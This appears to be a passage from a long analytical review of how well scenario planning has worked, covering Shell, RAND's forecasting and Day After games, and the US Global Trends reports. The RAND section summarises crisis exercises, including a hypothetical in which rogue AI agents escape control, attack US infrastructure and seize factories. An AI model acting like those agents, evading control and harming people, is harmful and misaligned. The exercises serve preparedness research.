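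Jefferson's examples of useful scenarios mostly involve Shell deciding not to spend money. In 1975 its chemicals planners read a rise in orders as a general recovery and considered a major expansion. Jefferson used the medium-term scenarios to help persuade them that customers were only restocking. In 1981 senior managers wanted a case for expanding oil refining in Europe, and he talked them out of it with a scenario called "Hard Times", in which oil prices rose sharply and then fell. According to the editors' introduction to Wack's article, Shell also sold its surplus oil that year while other companies were stockpiling because of the Iran-Iraq war, and prices then collapsed.

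These stories are plausible and fit what happened to the market, but the first two rest on the memory of the man who gave the advice, and the third on a magazine's summary. Jefferson had expected oil prices to fall before he wrote a scenario in which they did, and he might have opposed the refineries just as firmly without it. The scenario may have helped by turning one economist's opinion into a document that other people had to answer, but his account does not separate the scenario's effect from the effect of his opinion.

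Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, doubts that Wack's work affected Shell's operations at all. According to Turnbull, Fosbrook considers the method more a product of business schools than of business history. Turnbull replies that Wack's papers show that his forecasts influenced the company. The evidence on diversification supports Turnbull, but it provides almost no support for or against the claim that Shell's everyday operations adapted faster.

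### Other reasons for Shell's rise

In the late 1960s *Forbes* magazine called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the oil industry because of its weak finances. According to *strategy+business*, Shell later became one of the two companies that pulled ahead of the rest. The other was Exxon, whose success can hardly be due to Wack's team at Shell. The jump in oil prices also brought the whole industry very large profits, which Shell's planners called "the OPEC gift", after the organisation of oil-exporting countries. Shell also had the Brent field and a decentralised structure that suited a period when each country reacted differently.

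Shell was not alone in seeing trouble ahead. Andersson mentions a study in which its rival BP foresaw OPEC restricting supply, and Turnbull finds that BP and other companies gave governments similar warnings. The strategy+business profile says that everybody in the industry knew the old system was ending but nobody was prepared to act. If so, Shell's advantage would have to come from acting on common knowledge, but Wack's own figure of one third suggests that most of the company had not done so by early 1973. He adds that the embargo convinced any remaining doubters, but it must have convinced managers at other companies too.

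Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team. They found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. Both admire the practice, which makes this finding more credible. They believe scenarios written for a particular project or country led to better decisions, while the global scenarios helped only indirectly, for example by giving managers across the company a shared language and making it safer to disagree.

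### Governments as an audience

Andersson argues that Shell used the scenarios largely to influence people outside the company. By the late 1960s the oil companies were losing control of their concessions abroad and feared regulation at home. In Andersson's reading, the scenarios repeatedly contrasted a harmonious world of open markets, led by multinational companies, with a chaotic one dominated by governments. Planners used them to look for conflicts of interest within OPEC and, by the end of the 1970s, for ways to calm local opposition to drilling. Andersson also distrusts Shell's official history because the company paid the economic historians who wrote it.

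British archives support part of this argument. In May 1973 Shell's planners wrote a paper about a severe oil shortage, which they called "an extreme assumption", and urged governments to prepare, partly by saving energy. Turnbull explains that an oil company would want its customers to buy less because consuming countries that could show OPEC they had alternatives would have less reason to regulate or nationalise the oil companies. Shell also had close links with the Central Policy Review Staff, a unit that advised the prime minister, Edward Heath. Its head, Victor Rothschild, had been Shell's research director, and some of the unit's staff were on loan from the company.

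However, Andersson's reading does not explain everything the planners did. Cornelius and colleagues note that Shell kept its scenarios internal until the 1990s, although its planners briefed governments on them. A company that mainly wanted good publicity would have had little reason to tell its own managers that it was about to lose its concessions. The planners seem to have believed their warnings and also seen how they could serve Shell's interests.

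The warnings had little effect before the embargo. Barran and Rothschild both saw Heath in October 1971, but they spoke of a crisis ten to twenty-five years away. The Treasury and the Department of Trade and Industry expected oil prices to fall. When Rothschild sent a pessimistic briefing the next month, Heath feared that it would confuse ministers, and the government shelved it. In May 1973 Rothschild's unit produced a report with three scenarios, in which oil reached $3.75, $6 and $9 a barrel. The $9 scenario was closer to what happened than anything in Shell's January book, but the trade department continued to predict falling prices. The unit was still working on an energy-saving study when the embargo began, and it conceded in the first draft that saving energy offered "no solution to the immediate crisis".

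That December, with the crisis under way, Rothschild invited Davidson to present Shell's proposals to senior officials. Davidson later recalled that the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk.

### Better predictions and less attention

The scenario team came close to being shut down at least three times, according to Wilkinson and Kupers, and in the 1980s Shell's top managers largely ignored its work. The scenarios of 1982 and 1984 included a sharp fall in the price of oil, which had peaked at about $37 a barrel after the Iranian revolution of 1979. One of them, "Next Wave", suggested $18 by 1986 or 1987, and the price collapsed at the end of 1985. These scenarios seem to have described the fall at least as well as the 1972 and 1973 scenarios described the rise, but managers paid less attention to them.

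The team had also missed important events. Jefferson says that he had a hunch in March 1976 that opposition would eventually overthrow the Shah of Iran, and that only one colleague on the team supported him. A June 1978 scenario book mentioned a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia, less than a year before the Shah fell. Jefferson calls Wack and Newland "incorrigible optimists" and blames them for neglecting the risks in the Middle East, the subject on which their reputation rests. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom were Shell economists, add that the team later underestimated China's rise, the backlash against globalisation and the scale of global terrorism. By 2013 Shell had produced 34 rounds of global and energy scenarios and updates, most of them containing several different futures, so some were bound to resemble later events.

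Wilkinson and Kupers suggest that managers were indifferent because the planners may not have listened to what executives were worried about, or may have written too much about the wider world and too little about energy and Shell. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, began to interview the company's leaders at length before the team started writing. His successor spent six months on more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each. From 1989 the planners usually offered two scenarios, because managers given three had tended to pick the middle one as the best guess.

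Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) judge in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that senior leaders took more ownership of Shell's later scenarios, and that these were perhaps less farsighted but had a much deeper impact. Shell also had to train its staff and redesign its planning system before scenario planning became established there.

Shell's experience is a better argument for involving decision-makers than for trusting gifted forecasters. Its most useful technique may be the three-miracles scenario, which set out what would have to go right for the official forecast to come true. Any organisation can do this with its own forecast, and Shell did it without predicting when the crisis would come or how high prices would go. There is weaker but credible evidence that scenarios helped Shell to resist over-optimistic investment. The claim that they made Shell richer than its rivals rests almost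 entirely on statements by the company and its planners, and any serious test of it would have to count the money lost on Gulf General Atomics.

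## RAND's exercises, from nuclear war to artificial general intelligence

Shell's first scenario planners learned from Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND from the late 1940s until 1961. RAND did most of its research for the US Air Force in those years. It has studied uncertain futures ever since. Its staff developed robust decision making, expert panels for long-range forecasting, and a crisis game that they now use to prepare officials for advanced AI.

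### Kahn's nuclear wars

Kahn, a physicist, thought American planners avoided the details of nuclear war because the subject was horrible. He wanted to know how a war might start, which decisions could still limit it, and what condition the country would be in afterwards. Writing a scenario forced him to go step by step, from a border incident to an alert to a first strike. At each step he could ask what either side might have done differently and what it would have needed to prepare.

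Kahn's best-known table, in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), matches American deaths with the time the economy would take to recover: one year for 2 million deaths, 10 years for 20 million and 100 years for 160 million. He wanted to show that some nuclear wars would be far worse than others, and that measures such as fallout shelters were therefore worth paying for.

Nobody had any data on how economies recover from nuclear war. The political scientist Philip Green argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that deterrence theorists claimed a scientific authority that their assumptions could not support. Kahn's table also omits a mechanism, which is a worse problem than false precision. In 1983 a group of scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the climate, which would ruin harvests far from any explosion. Someone debating in 1960 whether 20 million dead meant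 10 years of recovery or 15 would have missed this larger problem.

Kahn had a reasonable defence. A government that builds no shelters has also made a decision, and critics can attack a written estimate more easily than an unspoken assumption. That justifies making rough estimates, but not treating them as measurements. It is unclear how much the work changed policy. In 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to fund fallout shelters, which Kahn had long advocated, but the Berlin crisis that summer was probably reason enough for the request.

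### How the long-range forecasts scored

RAND's researchers also developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire without knowing who else is taking part. The organisers send back the range of answers, with the reasons for the extreme ones, and the experts revise their estimates. Anonymity stops a famous or eloquent member from swaying the group. In *Analysis of the Future* (1967), Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, hoped that planners would replace "haphazard intuitive gambles" with careful analysis.

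Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method to forecast scientific breakthroughs and other developments decades ahead. The median answers put automated translation in the 1970s and controlled fusion power in the 1980s. Machine translation became good enough for everyday use only in the 2010s, and no power station runs on fusion. Two misses don't measure the accuracy of the whole list, but they show that experts can agree and still be wrong. People who see a group's median tend to move towards it, which narrows the range of answers whether or not the median is right. RAND later published a critical analysis of Delphi by its researcher Harold Sackman, who recommended that institutions stop using the method until experiments had validated it.

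After leaving RAND, Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute, where he and Anthony Wiener wrote *The Year 2000* (1967). The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the list, and they judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The failures include undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities. If "very likely" means a chance of at least 80%, about 80 or more of the forecasts should have come true.

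About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in each of the other eight fields. Albright recommends looking for sustained trends in underlying technologies, where growing capability makes more complex applications possible and falling costs let more people contribute. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder that also reviewed the book's forecasts, considers Albright's method reasonable.

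If a detailed scenario needs five independent innovations, each with a 45% chance of arriving, the chance of getting all five is about 2%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. Forecasts of AI capabilities look more like the 80% case, because computing power and costs have followed steady trends for decades. But the panel rated whether an innovation arrived, not how it affected jobs or relations between countries, so the score supports only the technical part of a transformative AI scenario.

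The failed predictions did not harm Kahn's reputation. According to a biographer quoted by Coefficient Giving, *The Year 2000* established Kahn as "the leader of futurology".

### The Day After format

Helmer valued games as well as questionnaires. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* quotes his argument that a player who faces an intelligent opponent has to consider aspects of a situation that a specialist would normally neglect. In the early 1990s RAND built a game that kept this benefit but had no opponent.

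The Air Force wanted to know how the United States should respond to the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) had groups of 6 to 12 people act as advisers preparing the president for a National Security Council meeting. Each exercise had three steps, and every step ended with a memo to the president recommending a decision.

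The first step was "The Day Of", when something changed the nuclear status quo, such as a hostile regional power beginning to threaten its neighbours with a new arsenal. The second was "The Day After", when somebody in the same scenario had used a nuclear weapon. The group then returned to "The Day Before", months or years earlier, and considered what the government could do now to make the crisis less likely or less damaging. Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for this kind of reasoning, in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work back to the causes.

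Millot and colleagues had considered other methods. A literature review would have covered only the few people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They rejected a survey partly because percentages would have suggested more precision than they could claim, much like the complaint about Kahn. A two-sided game, with one team playing the new nuclear power, might have gone differently each time, which would have made the groups' decisions hard to compare. Fixing the crisis in advance solved that problem, but the enemy then did whatever the designers had written, however cleverly the players responded.

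The study had 239 participants across four scenarios, set in the disintegrating Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Most groups preferred to stay out of a nuclear conflict when they saw no vital American interest at risk. They also wanted conventional weapons that could destroy a small nuclear arsenal, so that the United States would not need to use nuclear weapons. Millot and colleagues did not claim that their results were statistically relevant, but believed they had found the schools of thought that would dominate the debate in Washington.

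That claim is sensible for a game of this kind, though it depends partly on who the players were. RAND supplied 39 of the players and the Air Force's headquarters staff supplied another 32, together about 30% of the total. In the Korean scenario, RAND's people filled 27 of the 79 places. The study, which was for the Air Force, described air power as "uniquely suited" to the missions the players had in mind. This may have been right, but a study for the Navy might have concluded otherwise.

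Some of the options later became policy. One group of players discussed persuading Ukraine to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and the study warned that Ukraine might want security guarantees in return. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads and received security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. In December 1993 the defence secretary, Les Aspin, announced a programme to prepare American forces to fight opponents armed with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, much as the players had recommended.

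The game probably deserves little credit for either decision. Ukraine had already promised in 1992 to become a non-nuclear state, and the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War had alarmed the Pentagon. The games were a good guide to ideas already circulating in Washington, as their designers intended.

### From nuclear weapons to AGI

RAND reused the format in the mid-1990s for attacks on computer networks, and in 2025 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). One common definition of AGI is an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND calls the new series Infinite Potential. RAND's Rich Girven says the team ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, aiming for "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now reports hundreds of simulations.

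In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why they chose games. They think the effects of AGI are so uncertain that the US government will probably respond to one crisis after another rather than make most of its policy in advance. But it can prepare for those crises, as it does for wars and hurricanes. The exercise lasts two hours, needs no preparation and involves 10 to 16 people, who usually play senior officials advising the president. It is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

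In the Robot Insurgency scenario, somebody hijacks vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't know who did it. A week later in game time, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories.

All four groups most wanted to know who was responsible. If China had done it, players considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces towards Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly do both, so a wrong guess in the first week might have ruined the response. The groups also looked for actions that made sense whoever was to blame, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

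The other scenarios produced similar lists of missing information and equipment. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have built it already and asks the government for support. Players wanted a way to check such claims. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, in which an accidentally released virus, designed with AI, causes a pandemic. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be just as useful against a natural virus.

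The largest of these reports, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026. It covers 26 games that people from government, business and civil society played between April 2025 and May 2026. One scenario was an economic crisis, and the other concerned the response of business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace "every tool the government currently has to respond".

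### What the players' reactions show

The November finding summarizes what people said when they were asked to imagine a severe disruption, although it sounds like an economic estimate. The games cannot show how likely that disruption is, because the designers assumed it. Every group in the 26 games started from one of the same two scenarios, so the results are not 26 independent confirmations.

The claim about the government's tools is easier to check against other evidence. In the spring of 2020, more than 6 million Americans applied for unemployment benefits in a single week. The applications overwhelmed many states' systems, which is the kind of failure the players feared. But the government created new tools within weeks, through a relief package worth about $2 trillion that Congress passed that March. Job losses from AGI could be harder to handle because the jobs might never return,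 but two hours of discussion cannot settle whether a similar response would work.

The Robot Insurgency result has a similar weakness. The designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so players unsurprisingly wanted to know it. The more informative result is that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible, since the designers didn't dictate what players would do about China. An official could use that finding without believing a robot insurgency is likely, because it applies to any large cyberattack of unknown origin.

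The players' prior opinions also affected their recommendations. In Two Moonshots, players who worried most about falling behind China responded to the crisis by recommending faster American AI development, while those who worried more about the technology's dangers responded to the same crisis by recommending an understanding with China, even if that meant giving up some of the American lead. The game may have helped players see what they disagreed about, but Predd and colleagues do not report that it resolved the disagreement.

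The mix of players also varied widely. Across the four Robot Insurgency games, current and former government officials filled 17 of 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The third group had nine junior analysts and only one person with government experience, while the fourth consisted entirely of current or former officials. When Smith and colleagues write that participants "in all exercises" wanted something, they give these groups equal weight. Agreement between the groups is some evidence that a concern isn't limited to officials, but weaker evidence of how a real cabinet would behave.

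RAND's analysts also decide what goes on the final list. Their notetakers record both the capabilities that players request and those that the discussion only implies, which leaves room for interpretation. Smith and colleagues' funders include Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn. Both have spent heavily on reducing AI risks. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but no outside panel like Albright's has yet checked the conclusions of these games.

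### Other AI exercises

In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the race to build advanced AI, players act as governments and AI companies, so one team's decisions can provoke another in ways the designers did not plan. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games over four years. They found that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their countries.

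These patterns are better evidence about how a race might develop than anything from a game with a fixed script, because the players produced them. But the rules determine how far a team gets ahead by cutting corners on safety, so players will race if the rules reward it. The evidence also comes from structured interviews with three senior facilitators, who were recalling games they had run. Facilitators who have watched dozens of groups can notice things that no single player would, but they may remember the dramatic games best. Their recollections also do not show whether the players did anything differently afterward.

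RAND's European exercises led to conclusions similar to those from its American ones. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that international negotiations moved too slowly during the crisis, and that governments depended on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. The second problem closely resembles the one in Two Moonshots, where officials could not verify a company's claim to have built AGI. Because it arose in two different crises, it is less likely to be an accident of one script, though RAND ran both series.

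AI companies have begun to hold their own rehearsals, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Raw Story's summary of that report, *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), says that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them after a disaster. They consider the most likely disaster to be a cyberattack that knocks out services such as banking or the internet. Rehearsing the backlash will teach a company how to handle it, but to learn how to prevent the attack, the company would have to design the exercise around that question.

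### Whether anyone prepared

In the 1990s, every exercise in RAND's format ended with a return to the day before the crisis, when participants considered how to prevent it. In Infinite Potential, only some groups take this step. The others spend their two hours on the crisis, ending with a short review of their own earlier decisions.

This seems a real loss. In the Robot Insurgency games, players in every group wanted a way to shut down infected machines. In two groups that did go back, players discussed how to install shutdown switches in advance, and ran into problems with security, civil rights and getting many companies to cooperate. Players in a crisis can just wish they had such a switch, and they have to consider its drawbacks, including the chance that an attacker could use it, only when they imagine having to install it.

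Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five sets of plans that the players wanted, including backup systems for finance and food and a private channel for talking to China about rogue AI. They do not say that any agency has since built or adopted any of these, and they propose more games and analysis as next steps. That was reasonable in 2025, a few months after the first games. Some current officials took part, and they may have changed their departments' plans without announcing it. But the games are meant to improve preparedness, so RAND needs a record of what the players did to prepare afterward. It could ask past participants each year which items on the list now exist and who is responsible for them.

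In one of the games that Smith and colleagues propose, players could identify the attacker quickly, an ability earlier groups had asked for. This would be a useful experiment because the government could see whether these players argued less and chose better responses than groups without the ability, and so whether it is worth paying for.

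## The US intelligence community's Global Trends reports

RAND's games put officials through a single crisis. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* reports, published from 1997 to 2021, tried to give new American administrations a picture of the wider world in which crises happen. The council is a group of senior analysts who write long-range assessments for the US intelligence community. It produced seven editions, roughly one per presidential term, for policymakers to read early in the term while drafting a national security strategy. Each edition looked between 13 and 19 years ahead. All were unclassified, so anyone could read them.

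### Trends and invented histories

The March 2021 edition looked ahead to 2040. The council's Strategic Futures Group reviewed the earlier reports, commissioned research and consulted academics, business leaders in Asia, civil society groups in Africa and high school students in Washington. Its analysts started with population, the environment, economics and technology, where they thought the data allowed reasonably confident projections. They then considered how people and governments might respond, which was less certain because it depended on human choices.

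Finally, they combined several key uncertainties in different ways to make five scenarios. In one, democracies recover under American leadership. In another, the world breaks into self-sufficient blocs.

Some earlier editions presented their scenarios as fiction. The 2008 edition included a diary entry by a future president after a hurricane had flooded New York. Like RAND's games, this puts the reader in a decision-maker's position. But the invented diary appears in the same official report as population projections, and a hurried reader may trust both equally. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council said that its scenarios were not predictions and that the report was not the agencies' official, coordinated view.

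### How the predictions turned out

In *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022), James Wirtz, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, and Roger George, who spent 30 years at the CIA, reexamine Global Trends 2025, published in November 2008. Their main finding is that several analytical biases shaped its forecasts. They also complain that scholars and intelligence officers have spent little time on what makes such forecasts accurate, or on why analysts overlook some important developments altogether.

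Some of that edition's statements are easy to check now that 2025 has passed. The council expected a world population of about 8 billion by 2025, which was nearly right. It also expected China to have the second-largest economy by then. This was correct, but China overtook Japan in 2010, so a company that had planned around 2025 would have been 15 years late. The council also thought that fewer and fewer countries would be able to expand oil production significantly, but American output more than doubled within the next ten years because of shale.

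The most notorious miss is in Global Trends 2015, which was published less than a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Washington Times (2012) points out that the report predicted further terrorist attacks on American military and diplomatic sites abroad, but mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor a terrorist attack on American soil. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and critic of the series, told the newspaper that people inside and outside the intelligence agencies had noticed the growing threat from groups like al-Qaeda, but lacked the imagination to see where it might lead. This is a little harsh, because the same edition predicted that terrorists would become more sophisticated and aim for mass casualties. Global Trends 2015 got the trend right, but nothing in it would have led an official to look at airline security.

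Global Trends 2015 was also too optimistic about the economy. It forecast that global growth would return to the high rates of the 1960s and early 1970s, though it named a sustained financial crisis as something that could prevent this. The next edition, in 2004, projected that the world economy would be about 80% larger in 2020 than in 2000. The economy shrank in 2009, for the first time since the Second World War, and again in 2020, but at market exchange rates it still ended up about 70% larger. The projection was fairly close for 2020, but it gave no warning of the crash in between, which mattered far more to a bank or a finance ministry in 2007.

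In 2015, the council's chairman thought Global Trends 2015 had done "pretty well", apart from too much straight-line projection. The series has also predicted change that did not happen. The first edition, published in 1997, forecast that North Korea would be transformed within 15 years, ending military tension on the peninsula, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Warnings that were right but unused

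The council repeatedly warned of a pandemic. In 2004 its analysts wrote that some experts thought a new one was only a matter of time, and that it could halt global travel and trade. In 2008 they described a new, highly contagious respiratory disease that would probably start where many people live close to animals, such as parts of China or Southeast Asia. In the 2017 edition, a fictional economist looks back on a 2023 pandemic that cut travel and slowed trade.

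COVID-19 appeared in 2019, and these passages describe its economic effects well. The 2008 text was less accurate about the death toll. It described tens of millions of American deaths, while COVID-19 killed a little over one million Americans. The warnings were sound but didn't require unusual foresight, because the world had been through three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century and the SARS outbreak of 2003 had shown how quickly a new respiratory virus could spread.

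There is little sign that the warnings changed what the government did. The best-documented burst of American preparation began in the summer of 2005, when President George W. Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, and told aides that the country needed a plan. That November, with bird flu spreading in Asia, he asked Congress for $7.1 billion. A detailed account of a real pandemic seems to have moved him more than official warnings of a future one.

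Later governments let some of this work lapse. The national stockpile gave out most of its N95 masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and had replaced few of them by 2020. An official could have agreed with everything in Global Trends about pandemics and still not known how many masks to buy, or by when. *Foresight Myths, Debunked* (2025), from the Berlin research institute GPPi, similarly argues that such reports give a rough overview but are too general for one organisation's planning.

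Accounts of the series' wider influence disagree. *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* says it has had "little direct impact on policy". *The United States’ difficulty in accepting multipolarity*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), says White House staff typically rely on Global Trends when they draft the National Security Strategy. Both may be right, because staff can use the reports' description of the world in a strategy document without changing any budgets.

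The strongest evidence that the reports were used comes from the intelligence agencies themselves. The *Quadrennial Intelligence Community Review 2009* (2009) drew heavily on the 2008 edition for a set of scenarios. Its planners used them to consider what missions the agencies might have to perform by 2025 and what capabilities they would need, and hoped to influence the next National Intelligence Strategy. That strategy, published in August 2009, mentions pandemic disease, but swine flu was already spreading around the world and would have been reason enough to include it.

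The US Coast Guard had more success with its own scenario exercises. According to *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, even sceptics thought these were valuable, and the cost was modest. Coast Guard staff worked through the scenarios themselves, whereas most users of Global Trends only read the reports. This direct involvement probably helped, as it did at Shell.

A precise, confident estimate can also go unused. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes one from October 1990, in which the council predicted that Yugoslavia would fall apart within a year and that severe ethnic violence would follow. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the next June, and the wars began, but the estimate had almost no effect on American policy.

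Riehle cites a study by Gregory Treverton, who later chaired the council, and Renanah Miles of why the estimate received little attention. Senior officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union. The national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, and the deputy secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and were reluctant to accept the conclusion. The analysts had also written that the United States and its allies could do little to keep the country together, which gave busy readers a reason to move on. Even a government that cannot prevent a war can prepare for refugees or decide in advance whether to send peacekeepers. Officials might have paid more attention if the estimate had included choices like these.

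### Why nobody kept score

Between 1955 and 1962, US intelligence analysts wrote about 150 "validity studies" to check how accurate earlier estimates had been. They sorted judgements into sound, flawed and impossible to tell, but never calculated an overall score. A 1958 review of more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union found most of the judgements sound. It attributed the worst errors, including the failure to foresee the 1956 uprisings in Eastern Europe, to resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change. Global Trends had much the same weakness forty years later.

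The reviewers could not check some estimates because the events had not happened yet, and others because they were too vague. American policy could also change the outcome. In 1955 analysts predicted that Brazil would move to the left, and reviewers later thought that American economic aid was partly why it hadn't. Abbot Smith, who had helped to lead the work, concluded in 1969 that a complete tally would mean scanning at least 25,000 judgements from nearly 20 years, and that the result would not be worth having.

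Riehle explains that reviewers at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, grade a random sample of reports each year on standards such as clear logic and good sourcing. They normally skip the standard on accuracy because it is so hard to determine. In one exception, covering 2015, they found that 87% of the community's judgements about the future "tested accurate", compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. But they classed 45% of all the judgements as unclear.

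In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that these obstacles are mostly misunderstandings. A single forecast can be wrong through bad luck, but a large collection shows whether events that analysts call "likely" happen more often than those they call "unlikely". It doesn't matter that every question is unique, because the aim is to test the analysts' judgement, not to find the true odds of each event.

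Analysts also don't have to write in numbers, because the agencies already use a standard scale of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain". If the phrases are evenly spaced, each covers about 14 percentage points, so a scorer can treat "very unlikely" as roughly 21% and "likely" as roughly 65%. The scorer can then calculate a Brier score, the squared-error measure from the forecasting tournament, which here runs from 0 to 1. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

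Friedman and Zeckhauser reckon that four people, each checking one judgement per day, could keep up with Smith's 25,000. It would take five people if they had weekends and holidays off, but that is still a tiny cost for an intelligence service.

Their case is convincing for written estimates, but it does not solve the problem of what analysts leave out. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and found only three that were wrong. A score based only on those assessments would have been excellent, but as Riehle notes, the committee had completely missed the Berlin blockade of 1948 and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

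The method also needs a probability, and the scenarios in Global Trends have none. Suppose one of the council's analysts privately gave a 60% chance to "Competitive Coexistence", a 2021 scenario in which the United States and China trade heavily while competing for leadership, and another gave it 5%. If it came true, the first analyst would score 0.16 and the second about 0.90. The published scenario would be the same whichever of them was in charge, so nobody could use it to tell good judgement from bad.

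The chapters on trends are a better place to start adding probabilities than the scenarios. They contain many statements about populations, economies and technologies that an analyst could date, attach odds to and check every few years. A scenario's probability would be harder to check, because someone would have to define when "coexistence" had arrived, and the answer would come only in 2040.

The council replies that it wanted to help readers look further ahead and prepare for a range of futures, not to predict the world of 2040. That is a fair defence of the scenarios, but it doesn't excuse errors in the projections that the council made with some confidence. It also means that the series should be judged by whether it improved strategy. To show that, the council would have needed to record which decisions its readers changed, and there is little public evidence of that.

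### The end of the series

On 20 August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, began a reorganisation that ODNI (2025) said would shrink the office by more than 40%. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the staff had fallen from nearly 2,000 in February to about 1,500 by mid-August, and would fall further to about 1,300. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the changes announced the elimination of the Strategic Futures Group, whose main job was to write Global Trends.

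Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition. According to ODNI's fact sheet, they found that its authors had broken professional standards to promote political aims that conflicted with all of the president's national security priorities. The fact sheet also says the group had neglected its purpose and calls it a long-range forecasting arm, although the council had told readers in 2021 that its scenarios were not predictions.

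The fact sheet gives no examples from the draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether the analysis was biased. Conflict with a president's priorities is poor evidence of bias, since the agencies' own standards require analysis to be independent of political considerations. A useful report might also conflict with those priorities. Meyer, in *Why intelligence-based foresight has lacked impact*, observes that the most useful foresight disrupts existing policies and political narratives, and that bureaucracies and leaders find ways to stop it from emerging. Straight Arrow's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* raises the question of how the country will approach slow-moving risks such as climate change.

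Jay Clayton has since become director of the office. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) describes his sweeping changes to undo the work of the previous two directors. Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that Clayton is asking some former employees to return. In early November 2026, it was unclear whether the Strategic Futures Group or its report would return.

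The agencies still publish a yearly threat report, which Congress requires. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers AI but concentrates on dangers "primarily during the next year". That horizon is too short for decisions with long lead times, such as where to build power stations or how to retrain a workforce.

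## Robust decision making and adaptive pathways in water planning

Readers of Global Trends had to work out what the reports meant for any particular decision, whereas robust decision making (RDM) and adaptive pathways start from the decision. Both methods have been used most widely in water planning, where planners commit money to dams, pipes and flood walls that last for generations without knowing how much rain will fall or how far the sea will rise. Many planners also already have computer models of their rivers.

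RDM grew out of an argument at RAND. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. The voyage would take weeks, and everyone knew which forces each side had. RAND staff who distrusted its computer simulations of combat challenged the modellers to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modellers refused, saying their simulations offered insight rather than predictions, and the sceptics asked what such insight was worth. RDM's developers later found that even a model that predicts badly can be useful, because analysts can run it many times with different assumptions to find out which ones would make a plan fail.

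### Simulating a plan and measuring regret

In an RDM analysis, decision makers first work with analysts to write down their goals, the actions open to them, the uncertainties outside their control, and how all of these affect one another. They usually represent these relationships in a simulation model. For example, a water agency might want reliable supplies at a reasonable cost. It might be able to build recycling plants or pay people to save water, but not know how much rain will fall.

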